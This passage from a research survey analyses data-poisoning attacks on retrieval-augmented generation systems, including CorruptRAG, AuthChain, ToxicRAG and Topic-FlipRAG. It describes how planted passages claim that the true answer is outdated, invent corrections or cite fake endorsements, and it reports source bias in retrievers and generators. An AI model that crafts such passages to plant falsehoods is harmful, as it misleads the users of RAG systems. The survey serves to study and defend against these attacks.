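These figures are close to adoption rates, because the retriever selected the poisoned passage for 98% to 100% of questions in the same set-up. Zheng and colleagues do not name the model, but the figures are very close to their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o was harder to mislead. With one passage and no defence, the attack succeeded on 42% of HotpotQA questions, 29% of Natural Questions and 24% of MS MARCO.

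Removing the question from a passage raised the success rate on all three datasets when the passage came first. When the passage was in the middle, removing the question raised the rate on one dataset and lowered it on two. The main experiments used 100 questions per dataset, and if this test did too, chance could account for differences of three to seven points. The safest reading is that the question had little effect on the generator, rather than a harmful one.

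Position had a larger but uneven effect. Moving the passage to the middle lowered the average by 4.3 points when the passage contained the question and by 10 when it did not. On MS MARCO the drops were 11 and 17 points, while on HotpotQA the version with the question lost nothing. Naphade also found that earlier passages had more influence. Because many systems order passages by retrieval score, a passage that closely matches the question may come first and gain from its position, even if the match itself doesn't affect the generator.

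The unedited passages best explain why the two studies' results differ. Wan and colleagues used extracts of about 365 words from pages written for other purposes, and many probably didn't use the question's wording. Adding a sentence that connects such an extract to the question gives the model new information. PoisonedRAG's paragraph already answers the exact question and names its subject, so putting the question in front adds almost nothing.

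Other differences between the studies, including the models they used, may contribute. Wan and colleagues made models choose between two passages on disputed questions, while Zheng and colleagues asked mostly factual questions, supplied four other passages and let the model say that it did not know. But a difference in starting relevance is enough to explain both results, and it leads to definite predictions for the two passages about John Williams.

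| Planted text | Retriever | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Oblique passage | Ranks it low, especially if it matches words | May fail to connect it with the question, and will probably follow a genuine passage crediting Lalo Schifrin |
| Question plus oblique passage | Ranks it much higher | More likely to adopt it, because the question identifies the series |
| Direct passage | Ranks it high | Can use it at once, so it competes with the genuine passage |
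| Question plus direct passage | May rank it slightly higher | Little or no change |

To test these predictions, researchers would need to put all four versions in the same position beside the same genuine passages, which none of the studies described here did. Li, Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that making the oblique passage direct would help it more at the generator than adding the question would.

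### Matching words when the question is unknown

An attacker who does not know the question can still guess which words a retriever will match. Many RAG systems list their sources so that users can check the answers. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *The RAG Paradox* that these lists also show an attacker which websites the system draws on and what kind of text it retrieves from them. Their attack collects documents from those sites, keeps much of the vocabulary, reverses or scrambles the facts, and has a language model write new documents from the result.

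Choi and colleagues chose the wording to suit the retriever's preferences. Sparse retrievers favour the terms found in genuine documents, and earlier research had found that dense retrievers favour text written by language models. When they left out the step that preserves the original terms, BM25 retrieved fewer poisoned documents. The harm at the generator came mainly from the false content, since leaving out the reversed facts weakened the attack most.

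The size of the effect depended heavily on the retriever. With a Llama 3.1 generator, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by nearly 21% with the Contriever retriever, but by only 2% to 4% with the others. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell most with BM25, by about 10%. These figures measure lost accuracy on arbitrary questions, so they are not comparable with the success rates of attacks that aim to produce a chosen false answer.

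Choi and colleagues also ran a small test on ChatGPT and Perplexity, using five questions per subject. For people the researchers had invented and described online, both systems retrieved poisoned documents 99% of the time, and accuracy fell from 100% to 5% in ChatGPT and 35% in Perplexity. The models had no prior knowledge of these people, so these results are weak evidence of a preference for particular wording. For rare species, accuracy fell by 15 points in both systems, although Perplexity retrieved poisoned documents in 40% of cases and ChatGPT in only 20%. Some of the loss came from hedging. When asked about the snout of a rare frog, for example, Perplexity reported that its sources disagreed.

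*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) targets opinions on a whole topic, such as a public policy, about which users might ask dozens of different questions. The attack starts with a document that already argues for the desired side but ranks poorly. A language model adds points about the topic that the document lacks, while keeping its stance. The attack then adds a short string of words chosen to score well with a publicly available ranking model. These additions make the document relevant to more questions.

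This, too, is mainly a way to exploit the retriever. For comparison, Gong and colleagues adapted PoisonedRAG by putting one randomly chosen question from the topic in front of each document. On MS MARCO, with access to the ranking model, this raised a document's rank in 64% of cases and by 74 places on average, while Topic-FlipRAG raised it in 99% of cases and by 521 places. Matching one question's words evidently helps a document much less when users ask something else about the same topic. Topic-FlipRAG improved the rank in only about half of cases against Contriever, which it had not been tuned to.

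The attack also shifted the models' answers. Gong and colleagues scored each answer's stance as 0 for opposed, 1 for neutral and 2 for supportive. Under attack, the average shift was 0.49 with a Qwen 2.5 generator and 0.48 with Llama 3.1. About half of that shift also occurred without an attack, because the models' answers vary from run to run. Subtracting this variation leaves 0.26 and 0.24, compared with 0.09 and 0.10 for the adapted PoisonedRAG. The generators may simply have followed the balance of opinion in the three documents they received, which the attack had changed. The edits changed both a document's wording and its chance of being retrieved, so these results cannot show that a generator prefers the added words.

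## Claims of consensus, correction and authority

An attacker who plants a single passage usually has to compete with accurate ones. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 50 factual questions and found that usually fewer than three of the five retrieved passages contained the correct answer. Even two accurate passages would outweigh one false one if the generator simply counted. The attacker can get round this by including a reason to disregard the accurate passages. For example, the attacker might write that most reference works credit Lalo Schifrin with the *Mission: Impossible* theme because of an old error that the studio has since corrected, which makes each accurate passage look like another copy of the error.

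Statisticians call this explaining away, and a short calculation shows why it can be so effective. Suppose that each accurate passage is four times as likely to turn up if Schifrin wrote the theme as if John Williams did, and that the passages are independent. Three of them favour Schifrin by 4³, or 64 to 1. Now let c be the probability that, if Williams were the composer, an old error would have made all the older sources credit Schifrin anyway. The evidence from n accurate passages becomes

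$$\frac{P(n \text{ passages} \mid \text{Schifrin})}{P(n \text{ passages} \mid \text{Williams})} = \frac{1}{c + (1-c)/4^{n}}$$

If c is 0.1, three passages favour Schifrin by only about 9 to 1, and no number of further passages can push the ratio above 10 to 1. The attacker's story works by raising c. Nobody has shown that language models calculate anything like this, but it can be tested. If they do, adding accurate passages should quickly defeat a plain falsehood but do much less against one that comes with an explanation.

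### Calling the old answer outdated

Zhang and colleagues based their attack, CorruptRAG, on this idea. The passage opens with the question, as in PoisonedRAG, then describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by newer data. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer. One version uses a fixed template. The other uses a language model to rewrite the template as ordinary prose, with the aim of affecting answers to related questions too.

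When GPT-4o answered Natural Questions, the template succeeded on 89% of questions, the rewritten version on 85%, and a single PoisonedRAG passage on 52%. The retriever selected each of the three kinds of passage for 98% or 99% of questions, so the gap arose almost entirely at the generator.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test similar to the one suggested above. For each question, they added five texts with the correct answer and had the retriever return ten passages instead of five. The table shows attack success rates in per cent before and after these changes, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator.

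| Dataset | PoisonedRAG, one passage | CorruptRAG, template | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69 → 14 | 97 → 80 | 95 → 81 |
| HotpotQA | 83 → 1 | 98 → 74 | 97 → 74 |
| MS MARCO | 69 → 17 | 92 → 72 | 96 → 77 |

The plain falsehood nearly stopped working, while CorruptRAG lost 14 to 24 points. Some of the losses may have come from retrieval, since the new texts could have displaced the poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues give no retrieval rates for this test, but the difference between the attacks is too large for retrieval alone to explain.

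Their ablations, in which they changed one part of the passage at a time, are less informative about the cause. Deleting any one of four key words, such as "outdated" or "latest", lowered the template's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to between 91% and 94%, and made even less difference on the other datasets, so none of them is essential. Zhang and colleagues never removed the whole sentence that dismisses the correct answer, so they did not measure its contribution directly. Putting that sentence last instead of first lowered the template's success rate by 4 to 10 points and the rewritten version's by at most 3.

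Moving the question from the front of the passage to the end lowered the template's score by 13 to 19 points, although the retriever selected it at least as often. This seems to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' finding that PoisonedRAG loses little when it drops the question. The results probably differ because CorruptRAG's template contains two answers but not their subject, so the generator needs the question to interpret them. The rewritten version does include the subject, and the same move lowered its score by 8 points on Natural Questions, 10 on HotpotQA and none on MS MARCO.

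### Adding evidence and an endorsement

AuthChain, which Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented in *One Shot Dominance*, has two parts and does not depend on dismissing the correct answer. For the first part, a language model identifies what the question asks for, the people and things it mentions and how they are related, then writes a passage that covers all of them. For a question about who wrote the theme for the spy series that starred Peter Graves, the passage would connect the actor, the series and the supposed composer. Chang and colleagues call this a chain of evidence. The second part is a statement that a suitable institution has recently endorsed the false answer.

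They tested each part alone and both together on six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3. On Natural Questions, the chain of evidence succeeded on an average of 62% of questions, the endorsement on 55% and the combination on 78%. The endorsement succeeded less often than the chain because the retriever selected it for only 65% of questions, compared with 93% for the chain. Dividing success by retrieval gives a rough adoption rate of 85% for the endorsement and 66% for the chain. The rates for MS MARCO are almost the same, at 85% and 64%. On HotpotQA, where the retriever selected both nearly every time, they are closer, at 78% and 73%. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, the chain apparently helped the combination mainly by getting the endorsement retrieved.

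A second experiment tested the endorsement against accurate documents. Chang and colleagues took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and replaced the correct answer in genuine documents with a false one. They then compared these forgeries with versions to which AuthChain had added an endorsement. The table shows the attack's success rate, in per cent, without and with the endorsement.

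| Correct documents per forgery | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 37.6 → 71.7 | 41.1 → 55.4 | 17.9 → 55.5 |
| Two | 14.5 → 52.1 | 16.2 → 40.2 | 7.6 → 43.5 |
| Three | 7.6 → 47.0 | 16.8 → 42.9 | 2.5 → 46.1 |

With three correct documents for every forgery, GPT-4o almost never accepted a plain forgery but accepted an endorsed one nearly half the time. Endorsed forgeries succeeded hardly less often with three correct documents than with two, much as expected from the ceiling in the calculation. A recent date alone may have suggested that the other documents were old.

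The experiment can't separate the effect of the institution from that of the date, because AuthChain always supplies both. The endorsement also restates the false answer, which helps a passage no matter who is credited with the statement. A fairer control would have added a neutral sentence that repeated the answer without an institution or a date.

Chang and colleagues found that a chain of evidence helps accurate documents as well. When they rewrote true documents in this form and mixed them with three times as many false ones, the average accuracy of the three GPT models rose from 73% to 83%. After three rounds of related conversation, the attack's success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%, perhaps because the earlier discussion supported the correct answer.

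### Inventing a reason for the change

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) combines the two approaches. The attacker writes a passage claiming that people used to accept the correct answer, invents events that overturned it (such as a find in a studio archive) and lists several institutions that supposedly now agree on the false one. As in PoisonedRAG, the attacker first tests the passage on another model and revises it if necessary.

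Lu and colleagues tested four open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of three datasets. Each attack used one poisoned passage per question, and the retriever returned five passages. A language model judged whether each answer adopted the false claim, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of three human annotators. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the four models, in per cent.

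| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicRAG | 86–91 | 74–80 | 61–63 |
| AuthChain | 80–83 | 67–70 | 53–61 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77 | 55–63 | 58–62 |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58 | 39–49 | 28–45 |
| PoisonedRAG, one passage | 30–46 | 22–46 | 34–43 |

ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival attack was 5 to 9 points on Natural Questions, 7 to 11 on HotpotQA and 0 to 4 on MS MARCO. Retrieval limited its success on MS MARCO, where a poisoned passage reached the top five results for only 66% of questions, even counting passages written for other questions. A success rate of 61% to 63% was therefore close to the maximum.

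The experiments don't show that each row of the table, from bottom to top, adds an ingredient that makes the passage more persuasive. Lu and colleagues never tested the invented events without the institutions, or the institutions without the events. They varied the number of institutions requested from 5 to 25 and saw little change, but they did not try one or none. Five may already be enough, or the invented events may account for the whole effect. The researchers also did not fully equalise the length of the competing passages, and ToxicRAG did worse in some tests when they shortened it.

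Chance is a bigger problem than is apparent from the table. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks may not have faced the same questions. When Lu and colleagues reran ToxicRAG against Llama-3-8B to compare retrievers, nominally in the same set-up, its success rate fell from 88% to 71% on Natural Questions, from 80% to 70% on HotpotQA and from 62% to 56% on MS MARCO. A score of 71% on Natural Questions would have put it behind AuthChain and slightly behind the rewritten CorruptRAG.

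The test also shows little about whether poisoned text can outweigh several accurate passages. The index held only 115 to 127 clean passages, little more than one relevant passage per question, instead of the full Natural Questions corpus. The researchers then added 100 poisoned passages. Nearly half of the passages the generator received were poisoned, and most of those had been written for other questions. In a separate HotpotQA test, the researchers enlarged the index to as many as 100,000 clean passages, and ToxicRAG's success varied less than the CorruptRAG template's. But they chose the extra passages at random, and few would have contained the correct answer.

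The gap between the top and bottom of the table does hold up, at least on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. A passage that accounts for the rival answer, or claims backing for its own, does much better than one that only asserts its answer. There is better evidence that such a passage can outweigh several accurate ones in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, which added correct texts, and by Chang and colleagues, which included up to three correct documents, though both used older GPT models.

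### Claimed agreement and repeated text

A list of institutions in one passage is only a claim that sources agree, and models respond to it differently than to several passages that give the same answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) compared the two in 13 open models, using invented facts that the models could not know from training. Each model saw conflicting tables of facts about a fictional person, place or product and had to choose between two answers. Most models preferred a table from a government agency to one from a social media user. The researchers then added support for the social media user's answer in three ways and measured how far the models' answer probabilities moved.

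When two users each posted the same table, the average shift was 33.9 percentage points, and every model switched to their side. When the same user posted the table twice, which adds no new source, the shift was 30.0 points. When a single table carried both users' names, the shift was 6.2 points, and the models stayed with the government agency. The models were reacting mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to being told that two sources agreed.

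If this carries over to ordinary prose, ToxicRAG's list of institutions is a poor substitute for several planted passages. That would also help explain why 25 names did no better than five. But two anonymous users are much less credible sources than a list of institutions, and another experiment suggests the opposite. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) describes tests in which models were told how others had answered a question before answering it themselves. Larger unanimous groups moved the models more, particularly when the prompt described the group as human experts, although the groups' answers were on average no guide to the truth. So the number of people who agree can matter, at least when a prompt reports their answers directly.

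The same evidence can influence a language model's answer more when it is split into several records. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented 160 words of evidence from one document either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points across four small models. Merging evidence from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Part of the effect came from the extra headings and labels that four records need. When the researchers kept those constant, the effect was still positive in all 16 comparisons but fell to between 0.6 and 13.3 points.

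Liu and colleagues then wrote four differently styled records from a single invented marketing brief, as a company might to place the same claims on several websites. Presenting them as separate records rather than one added 10 to 27 points in three models but subtracted 4 in the fourth, Mistral-7B. The order of the records also strongly affected the results. So an attacker can benefit from repeating claims in different words, though not against every model. A system may also create repetition by splitting one planted document into chunks and retrieving several of them.

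The majority has a smaller effect when the passages come from real web pages. In Naphade's experiments, four models agreed with the majority of the retrieved passages on 68% to 73% of disputed yes-or-no questions, compared with about half expected by chance. The models changed their initial answers on only 10% to 22% of questions, so much of that agreement probably existed before they read the passages. When asked which passage had most influenced its answer, Llama-3.1-70B was right for just 26% of questions.

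### Named sources, dates and signs of method

Whether a passage names a source may matter more than which source it names. All 13 models tested by Schuster and colleagues preferred information with a source to information without one, and most ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. The ranking was weak in at least one model, Gemma-3-4B. Attributing a fact to a government agency raised that model's preference for it by about 30 percentage points when the competing fact had no source, but by only 3 when the competing fact came from a social media user. An attacker can attribute a passage to any source, and a generator that sees only the text cannot check the attribution.

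These results are hard to reconcile with those of Wan and colleagues, who found that adding scientific references to a web page didn't make it more convincing. The type of cue may explain the difference. A reference list makes a page look more scholarly in general, while an endorsement attaches an institution's name to the exact answer in dispute. Schuster and colleagues' use of bare tables may also have contributed, since the tables gave the models little other information.

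Most of the evidence on dates comes from tests of ranking. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), researchers added artificial publication dates to passages and had seven models sort them by relevance. All seven moved passages with newer dates up. The average date in the top half of the list became 0.3 to 0.4 years more recent with Qwen2.5-72B, and 1.0 to 1.3 years more recent with Llama-3-8B. A false date could therefore help a poisoned passage get past a reranker. Neither CorruptRAG's ablations nor AuthChain's cleanly show whether the date also makes a generator more likely to base its answer on the passage.

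Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, examined a subtler sign of authority, a description of how someone arrived at a figure. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. They measured how far the model's estimate ŷ moved from the other sources' average c towards the figure a given by one particular source:

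$$\mathrm{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

The score is 0 if the model follows the other sources and 1 if it follows the one that disagrees with them. In one example, a lone analyst put customer retention at 49%, while the other sources put it at about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the analyst's margin of error as suspiciously small but still estimated retention at 52% to 55%, a score of about 0.8 to 0.9.

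A lone source that only asserted a figure had little influence. When it also gave a plausible account of its method, the models moved their estimates most of the way to its figure, even though three other sources disagreed. Adding statistics strengthened the effect, and mathematically impossible statistics added about three-quarters as much as valid ones. When asked which source they would rely on most, the models chose the lone source 7% to 36% of the time if it gave a bare claim and 76% to 100% if it gave a sound method with impossible statistics. Technical language from the wrong field had much less effect on most models.

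All six models could spot some of these flaws when they reviewed the claim by itself, but they mostly failed to use that ability when combining sources. ToxicRAG's archive discoveries and AuthChain's linked facts may benefit from the same weakness, since they also read like an account of how someone found something out. This is an inference from numerical estimates in a staged discussion, and nobody seems to have tested it on poisoned passages.

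### Why developers cannot simply train the cues away

A true correction can have every element of a ToxicRAG passage: an old answer, a cause of change and an authority. A truthful passage about Pluto, for example, might say that astronomers counted it as the ninth planet for decades, that the discovery of Eris in 2005 forced them to reconsider, and that the International Astronomical Union reclassified it as a dwarf planet in 2006. A model that had learned to discount such passages would keep calling Pluto a planet whenever most of the retrieved documents were old. Operators use retrieval largely to keep answers current, so they need a generator that accepts corrections.

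Following the majority is often sensible too. If three independent sources are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them copied the third, the majority is right only 70% of the time. The generator would need to distinguish these cases, but the text may not contain enough information to do so. Liu and colleagues prove that if four independent reports and four versions of one report could consist of exactly the same words, no rule that uses only the words can tell them apart. A system needs information from outside the passages to do that, such as checks on where each one came from.

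Training can correct narrower mistakes. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and added a prompt telling it to consider the sources' credibility. Together, the training and prompt reduced the effect of repetition by 78% to 79%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preferences between sources. This worked because an exact copy never adds evidence, whoever posted it, whereas agreement between different sources often does. Schuster and colleagues decline to propose a correct ranking of sources for models to learn, partly because powerful groups can capture institutions, and people outside those institutions are sometimes more credible.

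Prompts that ask for more scrutiny have a similar drawback. When Pradhan and Goley told models to check whether each source's statistics were consistent, Claude Opus 4.5's score for impossible statistics fell by 0.24 and its score for valid ones by 0.05. GPT-5.4's scores fell by 0.19 and 0.15. The researchers describe this as blanket scepticism, which fits GPT-5.4 better than Opus. Impossible statistics are also easier to catch than an invented archive discovery, because a model can check them with arithmetic, while the invented discovery may contain no contradiction.

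Both teams suggest that models learn these tendencies from their training text. Schuster and colleagues propose that models absorb human judgements of credibility. Pradhan and Goley propose that careful descriptions of method usually accompany sound results in published work, so a model that learned to trust them would usually be right. Neither team tested its explanation by changing the training text. Pradhan and Goley found that later training with automatically checked answers made models more sensitive to how a method was described but did not teach them to check the numbers. That training rewards correct solutions rather than the responses people prefer, so the finding is weak evidence that preference training causes these tendencies.

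## Text written in the model's own style

PoisonedRAG, AuthChain, ToxicRAG and most similar attacks use a language model to write their false passages. The genuine passages in the same experiments mostly come from Wikipedia and other websites, and people wrote nearly all of them. If RAG systems favour text that resembles a model's own output, that preference could explain part of the attacks' success, even if the attackers did not intend to exploit it.

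Studies of whether models favour text in their own style often merge three claims: that a model favours text it wrote itself, that it favours text by any language model, and that it favours clearer and more complete text, whoever wrote it. These claims are hard to separate because a model's text usually differs from the human text beside it in all three respects. The retriever also needs separate tests because it is trained differently from the generator.

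### Source bias in retrievers

Source bias is a retriever's tendency to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. To measure it, researchers have a language model paraphrase every passage in a human-written corpus, put both versions in one corpus, and check which version ranks higher for ordinary queries. For example, the corpus might contain an encyclopedia paragraph crediting Lalo Schifrin with the *Mission: Impossible* theme and a model's paraphrase of it.

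Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, scored each ranking with NDCG, a standard measure that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. They calculated it once with only the human versions counted as relevant and once with only the machine versions, then compared the two:

$$\text{Relative } \Delta = \frac{\mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{human}} - \mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{machine}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{human}} + \mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{machine}}\right)} \times 100\%$$

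A negative value means that the retriever favours machine-written text. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the ½, but the reported figures include it.) On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the retriever ANCE scored 15.3 for the human versions and 24.7 for the machine versions, which gives −47%.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) used a simpler measure in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They gave higher places in the top five more weight, then subtracted machine-written text's share of the weighted places from human-written text's share. The two shares add up to one, so a score of −0.10 means that machine-written text took 55% of the weighted places and human-written text 45%.

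Earlier studies had tested only fully trained retrievers, so it was unclear whether the bias was inherent in dense retrieval. Both 2026 papers trace it to training on relevance labels, which mark the passages that answer a given query. Huang, Bi and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets, by about 0.10 on average. Five general-purpose embedding models and three retrievers trained without labels favoured machine-written text on some datasets and human-written text on others. The researchers then trained those last three on the labels in MS MARCO, after which they favoured machine-written text in 38 of 42 retriever-dataset combinations, up from 16.

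Xion and Nejdl ran a similar test with four retrievers and two datasets. Training on MS MARCO raised the number of combinations that favoured machine-written text from four to seven out of eight. They describe the shift as consistent, but the score moved towards human text in three of the eight. Three of the retrievers also became worse at finding relevant passages. The cleanest case is Contriever, for which they used a standard public version. Its scores on the two datasets went from +20% and +18% to −26% and −23%.

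A retriever's preference also depends on the text used to train it. When Xion and Nejdl trained the retrievers on human-written passages from Natural Questions, all four favoured human text. Training on machine-written versions of the same passages moved every score towards machine-written text, and Contriever's fell from +96% to −50%.

Length explains part of the bias. The machine versions used by Huang, Bi and colleagues were shorter than the originals in 11 of 12 document collections, by up to 19%, and dense retrievers tend to favour short passages. The researchers therefore had Qwen2.5 write new versions that were 3% to 45% longer than the originals. The five label-trained retrievers still favoured machine-written text in 64 of 70 combinations, but the average preference fell from about 0.10 to 0.05. Some of that fall may be due to the change of model, because Llama 2 wrote the shorter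 versions.

### How relevance labels teach a style

Relevance labels can teach a retriever to reward style because relevant passages differ from others in more than relevance. In MS MARCO, a language model finds the passages marked as relevant easier to predict than the rest of the collection. It also finds machine-written passages easier to predict than human ones. In contrastive training, the usual method, the retriever learns to score a relevant passage above non-relevant ones. If m stands for a passage's content and a for surface features such as fluency, the ideal score under this training is

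$$s^*(q,d) = \log\frac{p_+(m \mid q)}{p_-(m \mid q)} + \log\frac{p_+(a \mid q, m)}{p_-(a \mid q, m)} + C(q)$$

Here p₊ and p₋ describe the relevant and non-relevant passages used in training, and C(q) is the same for every passage. The middle term disappears only if passages with the same content have the same style in both groups. If 60% of relevant passages are fluent, compared with 40% of non-relevant passages with similar content, a fluent passage gains log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and any other passage loses the same amount.

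Huang, Bi and colleagues tested this account by changing only the non-relevant passages. The trained retriever favoured machine-written text by 0.02 when these were passages marked as relevant to other queries, so that relevant and non-relevant passages had a similar style, and by 0.11 when they were lookalikes drawn from the whole collection. The lookalikes were also harder to tell from relevant passages, so style may not explain the whole difference.

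It is still unclear which surface features matter most. Predictability has been the leading candidate, but its correlation with retrieval scores was no stronger than −0.033 in any of the five label-trained retrievers. When Xion and Nejdl compared the two versions of each passage, the version more predictable to the retriever got the higher score only about half the time.

Retrievers learn from relevance labels, which are separate from training for helpfulness and harmlessness, so their source bias isn't evidence that preference training makes poisoning work. The bias probably adds little to attacks on known questions, where retrievers already select most poisoned passages. It could matter more when the attacker can't predict the question and the planted passage ranks near the top-five cutoff.

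### Retrievers that match words

Sparse retrievers such as BM25 had seemed to have the opposite bias, towards human text. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that this bias depends on whether a human or a language model writes the query. They had Llama 3 rewrite the documents in eight datasets and GPT-4 rewrite the queries. With human queries, BM25 favoured human documents in all eight datasets, by 0.04 to 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1. With GPT-4's queries, the preference shrank in every dataset and was close to zero in seven.

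The explanation is that these retrievers favour documents whose words occur about as often as they do in the queries. For query likelihood, one of the four methods tested, the researchers proved an upper limit on the average score:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] \le -\mathrm{KL}(P_Q \,\|\, P_D) - H(P_Q)$$

P_Q and P_D are the word distributions of the queries and documents, and KL measures how far apart they are. The last term, the entropy of the queries' words, doesn't depend on the documents, so a set of documents can reach a higher average score the closer its word distribution is to the queries'. In the experiments, the difference between the KL values for human and machine documents correlated with the retriever's preference at 0.93 to 0.96 across the four methods.

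In many RAG systems a language model writes or rephrases the search query, which would remove much of the advantage that human-written documents have under BM25. Machine-written passages gain in this case because they share the query's vocabulary, which a person could copy just as well.

### Generated passages against retrieved ones

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* reports a much larger effect for generators. The researchers took questions from the Natural Questions and TriviaQA datasets and paired each one with the top-ranked Wikipedia passage and a background passage that a language model had written for the question, each about 100 words long. The model being tested answered from each passage separately. The researchers kept a question only if each answer appeared in its passage and exactly one of the two was correct, which left about a fifth of the questions. They then showed the model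 both passages in random order and checked which answer it gave.

In the main test, each model read passages it had written itself. The table shows the percentage of its final answers that were correct, depending on which passage was right.

| Model | Natural Questions, generated passage right | Natural Questions, retrieved passage right | TriviaQA, generated passage right | TriviaQA, retrieved passage right |
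|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 | 94.6 | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 | 94.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 90.2 | 18.6 | 92.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 70.8 | 21.5 | 81.2 | 22.2 |

Each model had answered all of these questions correctly when it was given only the right passage. When its own mistaken passage was added, it got about four in five wrong.

The researchers summarised the preference with a score that compares how often the model gave the generated passage's answer (ρ_gen) and the retrieved passage's answer (ρ_ret):

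$$\text{DiffGR} = \frac{\rho_{\text{gen}} - \rho_{\text{ret}}}{\rho_{\text{gen}} + \rho_{\text{ret}}}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the generated passage won three times as often as the retrieved one. Tests with this measure ruled out several simple explanations for the preference. GPT-3.5 still followed the generated passage 68% of the time and the retrieved one 13% on questions for which its remembered answer differed from both passages, so the preference doesn't depend on the generated passage repeating what the model already remembers. Changing the order of the passages made little difference on Natural Questions. Replacing the retrieved passages with ones that people had identified as containing the answer only lowered Llama-2-7B's score from 0.50 to 0.47, so poor retrieval wasn't the cause either.

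The models also favoured passages written by other models. The researchers concluded that the preference was usually strongest for a model's own text, but their results only partly support this. After they excluded questions where memory might have helped, three of four models scored highest with their own text on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, three models were tested with other models' passages, and two of them, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B, scored higher with Llama-2-7B's text than with their own. Each pairing of reader and writer also used a different set of questions, so small differences between scores mean little.

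### Similarity and completeness

The researchers attributed the preference to two other properties of the generated passages, similarity to the question and completeness. The preference was generally stronger when the generated passage exceeded the retrieved one in similarity to the question by a wider margin. This is only a correlation. They tried to vary similarity directly, but the models had difficulty writing passages that answered the question without resembling it.

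They tested completeness by having models write longer passages and then cutting these to the length of the retrieved ones, either at the end of a sentence or at an arbitrary point. They counted only questions to which all versions were about equally similar. The table shows how often the model followed the generated passage on Natural Questions, as a percentage of the cases in which it followed one of the two passages.

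| Generated passage | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Written to length | 88 | 80 |
| Cut at the end of a sentence | 74 | 63 |
| Cut at an arbitrary point | 74 | 61 |

Models evidently favor passages that cover their subject fully, and broken sentences do little to reduce that preference. On TriviaQA, shortening the passages had a similar effect on Llama-2-13B but only a small one on GPT-3.5. The models still favored the shortened passages over the retrieved ones, but the shortened passages were also still more similar to the questions.

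The experiment's main weakness is that the two kinds of passage had different purposes. The model wrote each passage to answer a particular question, while Wikipedia's editors wrote about a subject in general. A person asked for 100 words on the same question might have done as well as the model.

### The same content in different words

The preference largely disappears when the human and machine passages have the same content. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B paraphrase 1,000 human-written passages from each of two datasets, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Each model then answered a question from an original and its own paraphrase. When the two passages gave the same answer, the researchers asked the model which one it had used. When both passages were true or both were false, GPT-3.5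 chose its own version 57% and 59% of the time on the two datasets, and Llama 2 chose its own 52% and 41% of the time. GPT-3.5 more strongly preferred whichever passage came first, choosing it over 70% of the time.

For GPT-3.5, the result also depended on the prompt. When Chen, Jin and colleagues asked it to rate the passages' quality, it gave higher scores to machine-written ones, as judges often do. When they asked how suitable each passage was for answering the question, the difference was no longer significant. Llama 2 rated machine-written passages higher under both prompts.

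Their tests with false answers come closest to the comparison that attack studies lack. The researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a false one and paired it with a true passage by the other author (the model or a person). GPT-3.5 followed the false passage 30% and 31% of the time when it was in the model's own words, and 29% and 31% when it was in a person's. Llama 2 did so 19% and 33% of the time for its own words, and 19% and 32% for a person's. Authorship changed the rate by less than one percentage point in every case. In another analysis in the paper, also of true and false passages, the models chose their own text over human text between 45% and 58% of the time, so the real effect may be larger and may vary in direction.

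The models favoured these false passages far less often than those in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, probably because the passages were edited paraphrases rather than new text written for the question. Chen, Jin and colleagues also had the models write passages directly from a question and its correct answer. GPT-3.5 favoured these in 86% of cases on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO, compared with 38% and 57% for Llama 2. This test used just 100 passages and relied on the models' own reports of which passage they had used. Naphade's results for Llama-3.1-70B showed that such reports can be unreliable.

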